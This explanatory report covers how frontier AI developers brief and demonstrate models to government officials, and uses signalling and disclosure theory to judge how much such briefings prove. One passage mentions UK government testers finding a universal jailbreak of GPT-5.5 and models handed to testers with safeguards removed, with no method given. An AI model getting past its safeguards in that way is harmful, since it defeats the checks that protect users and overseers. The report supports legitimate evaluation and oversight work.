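# Briefings to governments on the reasoning abilities of frontier AI: their purposes and what they signal

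## What a capability briefing is and who takes part

A capability briefing is a meeting in which the developer of an AI model tells government officials what the model can do, often before the public can use it. The few companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, have held such meetings with national security officials since at least 2023.

In the summer of 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed American national security officials an unreleased technology known internally as Strawberry. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported this, citing one person with direct knowledge of the meetings. Her one-sentence description of the meetings doesn't include an agency, a date or a task. The case raises three questions that also apply to every later briefing: why a company would show officials a product before releasing it, what the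 officials learned, and what, if anything, the government did as a result.

### Four kinds of contact

News reports tend to cover several kinds of contact between AI developers and governments together. In spring 2026, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* described four in one story. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 federal cyber staff in Washington. It was starting briefings for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and taking applications from agencies that wanted to use the model. The National Security Agency was testing Anthropic's rival model, Claude Mythos Preview.

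| Contact | Who chooses the tasks | Who sees the results | What remains in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken briefing | No live tasks; the company picks which past results to report | Officials hear a summary | Slides and officials' notes, seldom public |
| Demonstration | Usually the company | Everyone in the room, once | Notes, and sometimes a press report |
| Pre-release access for testing | Government testers | The testers, agencies they share with, and often the developer | A test report, which the agency may or may not publish |
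| Delivery for government use | The agency's own staff | The agency | A contract and the agency's records of use |

Spoken briefings leave the least public record. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said publicly only that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive cyber abilities. Later that year, several companies told the government about progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that this stayed secret for months.

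A demonstration lets officials watch a model work, though they see only the attempts that the company chose to run. It can also serve as a sales event. At the Washington meeting, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued for the company's plan to release the model widely. Agencies that wanted it could apply through the same vetting as commercial customers.

When a government gets access to a model before release, it sets the questions. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure the model's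 underlying ability instead of its tendency to refuse.

Testers also report results that a company has little reason to show in a demonstration. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote on its blog that Mythos had completed a simulated attack exercise called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. A live demonstration could easily have shown only one of the three successful attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the problem.

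When a developer delivers a model for the government to use, the government becomes a customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its own hub for generative AI, in December 2025, and that President Trump directed the national security agencies in June 2026 to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Outsiders cannot always tell whether an agency is testing a model or using it. Axios did not specify whether the NSA was testing Mythos to assess its dangers or to adopt it as a tool, and the agency may well have been doing both.

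### What a reasoning model is

Strawberry mattered to officials because it was an early reasoning model. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Earlier chatbots mostly began answering immediately, but a reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

Developers train models to do this well through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI has given only a general account of how it trained o1, the model that came out of Strawberry. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its own method in more detail, and it is simple enough to follow. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set it out, the training program gives the model a problem with a known answer and collects 16 attempts. A fixed rule then checks each final answer: for mathematics it compares the result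 with the correct one, and for programming it runs the code against test cases. Nobody grades the steps in between. Each attempt receives a score relative to the rest of its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on the size of each update. The model learns only from problems it solves some of the time, because if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, no attempt scores higher than the others.

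DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the share of problems the model solved in one try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this behaviour.

Generating those extra tokens takes computing power every time someone asks a question. This is test-time computation, as distinct from the computation used in training, and a developer can get better answers by using more of it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that on the same AIME exam, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The same o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer out of 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a scoring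 model ranked 1,000 attempts.

This makes it harder for an official to say what a model can do. A demonstration shows performance at one level of spending, and a user with more money or time may get further. In the encryption disclosures of 2026, for example, the companies had not broken encryption, according to VandeHei, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Why better reasoning matters to security officials

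People in national security care about AI models' mathematical ability because much of modern encryption rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A model that is good enough at mathematics might find a shortcut. That worry was behind an NSA warning in December 2026, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

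Finding software flaws is similar. A person or a model has to follow, step by step, what a program does with an input its developer never expected. An attack on a test machine either works or fails, so success is also easy to check, and the reward method described above suits the task. In science, the concern is that a model might help someone plan or troubleshoot experiments to develop biological or chemical weapons.

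OpenAI's figures show one model improving in all these areas at once. Between GPT-4o and o1, the competitive programming rating rose from 808 to 1,673, or from the 11th to the 89th percentile of human competitors. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 50.6% to 77.3%, though physics gained 33 points and biology fewer than 8. Anthropic likewise attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill in coding and reasoning. These results don't prove that training in one field caused the gains in another, because the companies have not published which problems they trained on.

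Experiments on smaller models come closer to an answer. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compared the effects of training on one subject at a time. Training on mathematics alone carried over well to other subjects. Training on code alone gave the best code scores but carried over much less. Training on science alone, with another language model judging the answers, brought no meaningful gain on a hard science test. In security, the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised scores by 5.8 points on tracing vulnerabilities to their root causes and by 9.7 points on identifying attack techniques, but lowered them by 2.9 points on a third test. Because the training mix included security examples, these results don't isolate the effect of mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer as still actively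 debated. A jump in mathematics is therefore a fair reason for officials to test a model's other skills, but it can't replace those tests.

### The government bodies

These bodies recur in the history of the briefings:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Since June 2026 its director has also decided which models count as "covered frontier models", a category for advanced cyber ability.
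- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
- CAISI tests models and serves as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises the president on science and technology.
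- The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies, the NSA among them, and in October 2026 became the administration's coordinator for AI.
- Congressional committees control budgets and question officials, sometimes behind closed doors.
- UK AISI tests models for the British government. Until 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
- The UK National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on cyber defence.

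CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in 2025, and ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISI is the better-known abbreviation, so this report also uses it for CAISSI.

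CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it is not entirely clear who runs it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item that relays The Information, reports that the heads of the two White House offices have managed it jointly since about April 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI has had no permanent director for months and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. That seems too strong given CAISI's 40 evaluations, although the gap in resources is real.

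### What outsiders can know

Classified information is information the government has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the benchmark for covered frontier models classified. Outsiders can therefore know that the benchmark exists, but not what threshold it sets or which models have crossed it.

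"Off the record" is an agreement between a speaker and a listener, usually a reporter, that the listener will not publish what the speaker says. It has no legal force. An anonymous source has a different agreement with the reporter, who may print the information but not the source's name.

Silence after a briefing is weak evidence that nothing came of it, because much of what stays hidden is neither classified nor off the record. Companies keep their own secrets. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reported that the two companies withheld their testing methods and the dates of their encryption findings. The June order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers share models with the government. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records, exempts trade secrets as well as classified material.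 Sometimes officials simply do not publish. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in September 2026 the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

The public's information comes from sources of very different strength. The June order is a signed document. The claim that CAISI staff now report informally to the White House comes from two former officials, who asked the Associated Press for anonymity to protect current staff. VandeHei's account of the encryption talks does not attribute its central claims to any identifiable person, although a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed part of it. Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In June 2026, Juby Babu of Reuters reported that the administration had asked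 OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but the report relayed The Information's account of a company memo, so the two outlets count as one source.

The history below includes the number and positions of unnamed sources where the outlet gives them. "Reportedly" means that no document or named speaker has confirmed the claim. A link between a briefing and a later policy is called an inference if the only evidence for it is that the policy came after the briefing.

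## Why companies show models to officials, and how much a demonstration proves

Companies rarely say publicly why they asked for a briefing, and one meeting can serve several purposes. The purpose affects how much officials should trust what they hear. A company that wants help protecting a model has less reason to exaggerate than one that wants a contract.

### Six possible purposes

A company may want to warn officials. If a new model can find flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, agencies need time to act before attackers get a similar model. The best evidence that a company meant to warn officials would be a meeting well before release, with an agency that can act on the problem, at which the company reports something awkward for itself. Launching the model a few days after the meeting, too soon for anyone to fix the flaws, would be evidence against that purpose.

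A company may also show a model to officials because it needs help that only a government can give. Most of its staff have no access to secret weapons research, so they can't always judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous. They also know less than an intelligence agency about how foreign spies steal files. Signed testing agreements are good evidence of this motive, as are changes the company makes to a model after government testers report back.

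Briefings meant to sell a model leave the most paperwork. The signs include procurement staff among the guests, an application form at the end and a contract some months later. OpenAI's Washington demonstration of GPT-5.4-Cyber came with an application process, but a company that sincerely wanted to help defenders would also offer them the model.

A fourth purpose is to get computing power and electricity, or permission to build the data centres and power plants that supply them. Evidence of this purpose would be a company asking the government for any of these and citing the model's new abilities as the reason.

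Influence over coming rules is harder to trace. Companies state many of their wishes openly. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI submitted proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). The government had asked every respondent for permission to reuse their submission without attribution, and OpenAI gave it on the cover page, so a company's sentence can end up in a federal plan with no sign of where it came from. For a private briefing, the evidence of influence would be a policy request in the slides, or a draft rule that later changed in the company's favour. Even then, officials might have reached the same view on their own.

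The last purpose is publicity. Saying that national security officials had to see a product first makes it look impressive, and critics later described Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as marketing. A company that wants publicity will let the news out, probably near a launch or a funding round, so publicity is an unlikely motive for a meeting that both sides kept quiet for months. The motive for the Strawberry meetings is less clear. The news came out before the release, but readers can't tell whether The Information's one source worked for OpenAI or for the government.

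### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

One written request is a letter that Lehane sent on 26 May 2026 to the four party leaders in Congress about a shortage of "strategic compute". Lehane (2026) defined this as a dedicated, ready supply of the chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators that the government needs to run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil that the US government stores in case supply is disrupted, but acknowledged that the two differ.

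Lehane argued that because models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer to install, delay could leave defenders "still preparing for the last capability jump when the next one arrives". His example of good preparation was Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It already had a supercomputer, Venado, on which researchers could run OpenAI's o3 reasoning model for national security work. Lehane described this as an exception in an underequipped government. He cited a New York Times report from four days earlier that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, and told the leaders that the problem went beyond a one-time funding request.

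The letter shows that OpenAI used the prospect of capability jumps to argue for public spending on computing, but not that any particular briefing had the same aim. OpenAI would gain if agencies could run more of its models, and Lehane also promoted two of its security offerings, Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber. But he named no sum, did not ask the government to buy computing power from OpenAI, and wanted the government to control the new capacity.

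OpenAI has a large stake in whether officials believe that AI is advancing quickly, because its planned data centres need so much electricity. In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) put the planned capacity of Stargate, its data-centre programme, at nearly 7 gigawatts. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* proposes that the United States build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice the 51 gigawatts that the country added in 2024. China added 429 gigawatts that year.

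Lehane gave no figure or test result for one of his central claims, that there was a "sharp jump" in cyber ability from one generation of models to the next, so his readers had only his word to judge it by.

### How much bare statements can tell officials

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that require no money or effort from the speaker and that the listener can't check. Such statements can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who then makes a decision that affects both. When their interests differ, the sender can't credibly report an exact value, but may credibly report a range. The ranges can be narrower, and so more informative, when their interests are closer.

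A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose an AI system's ability is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Officials want their response to match the true ability, and the company always wants a response 0.1 higher. If officials believed exact reports, the company would add 0.1 to each one. Once officials learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add 0.2, and so on until the reports meant nothing.

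The company can credibly send two vague messages, "low" for an ability below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. Officials respond with the average of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. Below that point it prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted a response at least 0.25 higher than officials did, officials could learn nothing from its messages.

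A spoken briefing is therefore most useful when the company and the officials want nearly the same outcome. Both lose if a foreign intelligence service steals the model, so officials can give some weight to a general statement that it needs better protection. If the company hopes to sell them the model, they should give less weight to a general statement that it would transform their agency's work.

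Claims that are not costly signals can still be informative. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without such signals. Some statements in a briefing also carry legal risk, since knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with situations like this, in which a speaker can lie but is worse off for doing so. The threat of prosecution works better on precise claims than on vague ones, because a company that invents a test score has made a false statement, while one that talks of a "step change" has expressed an opinion.

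### When a cost makes a message credible

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for a sender whose message was false. Spence (1973) developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling*, where employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to everyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

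- Less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be more than 1.
- More productive workers get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be less than 2.

With any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, so the employer's belief about educated applicants is correct. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. It works as a signal because it is harder for the less productive workers. If it were equally hard for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

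People often overlook that condition when they treat any sacrifice by an AI company as proof of sincerity. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Withholding a model means giving up sales, but a company whose model was mediocre, or too expensive to run for many customers, would lose less this way than a company with an excellent one. To meet Spence's condition, the company with the excellent model would have to lose less. The decision is still some evidence of concern, but officials couldn't infer the model's abilities from it.

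Giving government testers access to a model comes closer to meeting the condition, because their tests could expose a company that has exaggerated, while a company that has described its model accurately risks little.

Reputation can also help keep companies honest. Spence chose job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers, by contrast, return to the same officials with each new model, so being caught exaggerating once could hurt them for years. This risk deters a company only if officials eventually find out how the model really performed.

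*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI policy. It covers military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models, and divides costly signals into four kinds. For each kind, the last column below adds a possible counterpart in a company's dealings with officials, which does not come from the study.

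| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | Possible counterpart for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | A public promise not to release a model until government tests are complete |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Paying for a secure site where officials can run the model |
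| Installment costs | Over time, in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | Giving testers access to every later version |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Security work that later makes the product easier to sell |

In the study's company case, Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic incurred an installment cost by waiting, which signalled that it was willing to avoid a rush to market.

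CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down or breaks its word. That definition suits promises and threats, but most of a capability briefing consists of claims about what a model can do now, and a company can overstate those without breaking any promise. The four kinds of signal therefore help officials judge a company's intentions more than its test results. CSET also warns that companies may see the losses differently from governments, and that officials may misread a signal if they lack the context to assess the technology.

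### What officials can infer from silence

Officials can check some claims for themselves, so they don't have to trust the company. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) studied a seller who may be vague or silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify every statement at no cost. In his example, the seller has a box that buyers can see holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does best to tell them the true number.

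Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion and named a regulated firm that selects data for its regulator as one case it could describe. If the conclusion held for AI briefings, officials could treat every missing result as a bad one. But Milgrom pointed out that it rests on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both product information and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

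Real companies often keep quiet without such a penalty. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. One explanation in the paper is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news or has no information to disclose.

The box of apples can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that a share *p* of sellers have counted their apples, and that buyers can't tell which sellers these are. A seller who has counted only 20 can keep quiet and pass for one who hasn't counted. Sellers stay silent up to a threshold *t*, which equals the number of apples that buyers expect from a silent seller:

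*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

The first term in the numerator stands for sellers who haven't counted, whose boxes hold 50 on average. The second stands for those who have counted and found fewer than *t*. The value of *t* is about 41 if half of the sellers have counted, and about 24 if 90% have. Buyers can conclude that a silent seller's box is empty only if they are certain that every seller has counted.

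Officials usually resemble the less certain buyers. They know which models a company sells, but may not know which others it has trained or what it has tested them on. A company that doesn't mention code-breaking may have no model that is good at it, may never have tested for it, or may have a result it prefers to keep private. Requiring the company to list all its internal models and the tests run on them would bring officials closer to Grossman's conditions, even if it didn't share the results, because they could see which results it had withheld.

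An AI developer's silence is also harder to interpret than an apple seller's, because developers differ in what they want to hide. The apple seller always wants buyers to think that the box is full. A developer looking for a contract wants officials to think that its model is powerful, so if it doesn't mention a dangerous ability, the model probably lacks it. But a developer that fears regulation may want its model to seem harmless, and the model may well have a dangerous ability that the developer doesn't mention. Officials therefore need a view of the company's motive before they can infer anything from its silence.

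### Why it matters who picks the tasks

Even if a company would answer any question, officials have limited time to ask. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many results, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that each unreported result is no better than the worst one he has seen. A one-hour demonstration is similar, except that officials may not know how many other results exist.

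An invented example shows what this does to the evidence. Officials think there is a 0.30 chance that a new model is a capability jump. If it is, it succeeds at any given task with probability 0.9. If it isn't, it succeeds with probability 0.3. The example treats the tasks as independent, so that within each of these two cases, success at one task doesn't change the chance of success at another. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a jump after officials have seen a result:

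P(jump | result) = P(jump) × P(result | jump) / [P(jump) × P(result | jump) + P(no jump) × P(result | no jump)]

For one task that an official chose and the model passed, this is 0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48, or about 0.56.

Now suppose the company tries five tasks in private and shows the officials one success. A model that isn't a jump fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the company would still have a success to show 83% of the time, compared with nearly always for a model that is a jump.

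| What the officials see | Chance of seeing it if there is a jump | Chance of seeing it if there is no jump | Probability of a jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task chosen by an official, passed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| The best of five tasks chosen by the company, passed | more than 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Three tasks chosen by officials, all passed | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The first two demonstrations could look exactly the same to people in the room, but one raises the probability of a jump from 0.30 to 0.56 and the other raises it only to 0.34. Officials who don't know about the other four attempts will use the higher figure when the lower one is correct. The easiest remedy is to ask how many tasks the company tried and what happened on the rest. If the company could prove that the model had passed all five, the probability would be 0.99, so the demonstration is weak evidence mainly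 because the company can hide failures. Officials can also choose the tasks themselves on the day, so that the company can't show only the ones the model passed.

The same arithmetic applies when a company wants to make a model seem less capable. If officials choose a task and the model fails, the probability of a jump drops to 0.06, but it should drop only to 0.15 if the company shows one failure picked from five attempts.

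Real tasks are rarely independent. One trick might solve three puzzles of the same type, and in the extreme case three successes would prove no more than one, leaving the probability at 0.56. Officials learn more from three tasks that differ from one another. They also need to know the rate at which an ordinary model succeeds, which is 0.3 in the example, and can estimate it by giving the same tasks to a model already on sale.

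Forcing companies to report every result would help, but a company could still gain by designing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009 working paper; published in the American Economic Review in 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor may design any investigation but must report its full outcome honestly. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

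The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After such a result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60% of the time although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

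A developer could do something similar with an agency that will fund a programme if it thinks a capability jump is at least as likely as not. The developer would choose tasks that a much more capable model would always pass and that weaker models also pass fairly often, then report every score truthfully. The prosecutor example is extreme because Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender choose any test and commit to reporting the result. Few companies have that much control, but officials should still look at how a test was designed as well as whether the company reported it honestly.

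### Dependence on companies and regulatory capture

Officials who see an occasional demonstration can correct for its bias, but those who get most of their knowledge of AI from a few companies for years may come to see the subject as the companies do. Researchers discuss this as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns public policy to its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which frontier AI meets: rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and a concentration of resources.

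Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a fairly strict definition of capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). It requires a policy outcome that is against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts and asked which channels of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, information management (choosing what to reveal and withhold) in 9, and the social or technical status of company people in 7.

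A demonstration can involve all four. The company decides which ability officials will discuss, may add a policy request, shows its best results, and sends engineers or a chief executive whom officials admire. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that former officials who had joined a cryptocurrency exchange testified before Congress, mixing helpful expertise with points that suited their employer. A listener without expertise would struggle to separate the two. Another risk is that officials begin to debate policy only in technical terms, which the companies will always know more about.

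The interviews give less support to the idea that officials come to identify with the industry. No interviewee suggested that this had happened in AI, although earlier research had described it among financial regulators. Most did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. The interviews took place before the Strawberry meetings and the later growth in government use of AI, so they can't show how officials have changed since. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger charge, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

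Accusations of capture can also serve an industry. If voters believe that companies wrote a safety rule for their own benefit, the rule is easier to defeat. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes this tactic. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies that warn about capture are sincere.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that industry can capture policy through the information in public comments alone. That finding may not apply to private briefings, because no university or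 rival firm is present to object, whereas anyone can answer a company's public comment with one of their own.

The main reply to the capture worry is that officials who refuse briefings will know even less. Wei and colleagues partly agree, because industry can give regulators technical expertise and a view of systems that they would not otherwise see. The invented example also supports this reply, because even the best of five tasks contains a little information, which officials can use without being misled if they know how the company selected it. An agency that stayed away would still be at 0.30, and might hear of a real jump only when the product went on sale or an attacker used it.

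The reply assumes that officials discount what they see and can check it elsewhere. If they assume a selected success is typical, they may be worse off than if they had not attended. This risk depends largely on whether the government can test models itself. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy work, and better access to policymakers for groups outside the industry. Officials could still accept briefings if these recommendations were adopted.

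## From early previews to the Strawberry demonstration, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI was showing new AI systems to American legislators before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to demonstrate DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). By June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress.

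The best-documented early showing of GPT-4 took place in January 2023, about two months before OpenAI released the model. It was at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress held by the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. The New York Times reported five months later that Altman had "previewed" GPT-4 there, which could mean that he ran the model or only described it. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), written during a visit that January, covers what he told policymakers about ChatGPT and OpenAI's path to human-level AI, but doesn't mention GPT-4. The evidence for the preview is therefore one newspaper's account. There seems to be no comparable public evidence that national security officials saw GPT-4 before its release.

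Altman returned in May, when GPT-4 was already on sale. At a dinner for 60 members of the House, he put ChatGPT on a big screen and asked it to write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts. The guests could judge the result for themselves, but they learned nothing from it about hacking or weapons. After testifying in the Senate the next day, he briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned that Altman was a stakeholder as well as an expert.

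Officials also heard from people outside the companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a White House briefing by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, who clearly meant to warn officials. He brought a box of test tubes containing ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and told them that a chatbot had given him the recipe.

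### Promises and reporting duties in 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their systems for security risks before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. The commitments did not give any government agency the right to run its own tests on a model.

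Within a year, OpenAI employees were questioning how well the company was keeping its word. The Sun Journal reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush testing of GPT-4o for its May 2024 launch. Its three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson responded that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments, but she didn't announce any penalty.

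Biden's *Executive Order 14110* had made some reporting compulsory on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft, who held the finished models, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do harm.

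Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days to do that many. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

These thresholds didn't count test-time computation, so a reasoning model below them could still do better than its training total suggested. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model that came out of Strawberry, and outsiders can't tell whether the company had to report the model. If it did, some officials may have learned of the model from a confidential report as well as from a demonstration.

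Days after the order, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Vice President Kamala Harris used the occasion to announce the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, and Britain launched its own institute. By the end of 2023, both governments therefore had a body that could test unreleased models. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already pledged that year to share models with the British government.

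### The Strawberry demonstration

The public already knew about Strawberry when it learned of the meetings with officials. Reuters had reported that the project existed in mid-July 2024, and in August Altman posted a picture of strawberries. On 27 August The Information published a long article about the technology, along with a newsletter by Palazzolo that contained the single sentence about the government.

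Palazzolo referred to "those meetings", so there were at least two. She wrote that Altman's team had "demonstrated" the technology, so officials apparently saw it at work. She didn't say whether Altman attended, how the officials reacted, whether they could set a task of their own, or whether they saw the full model or a smaller version.

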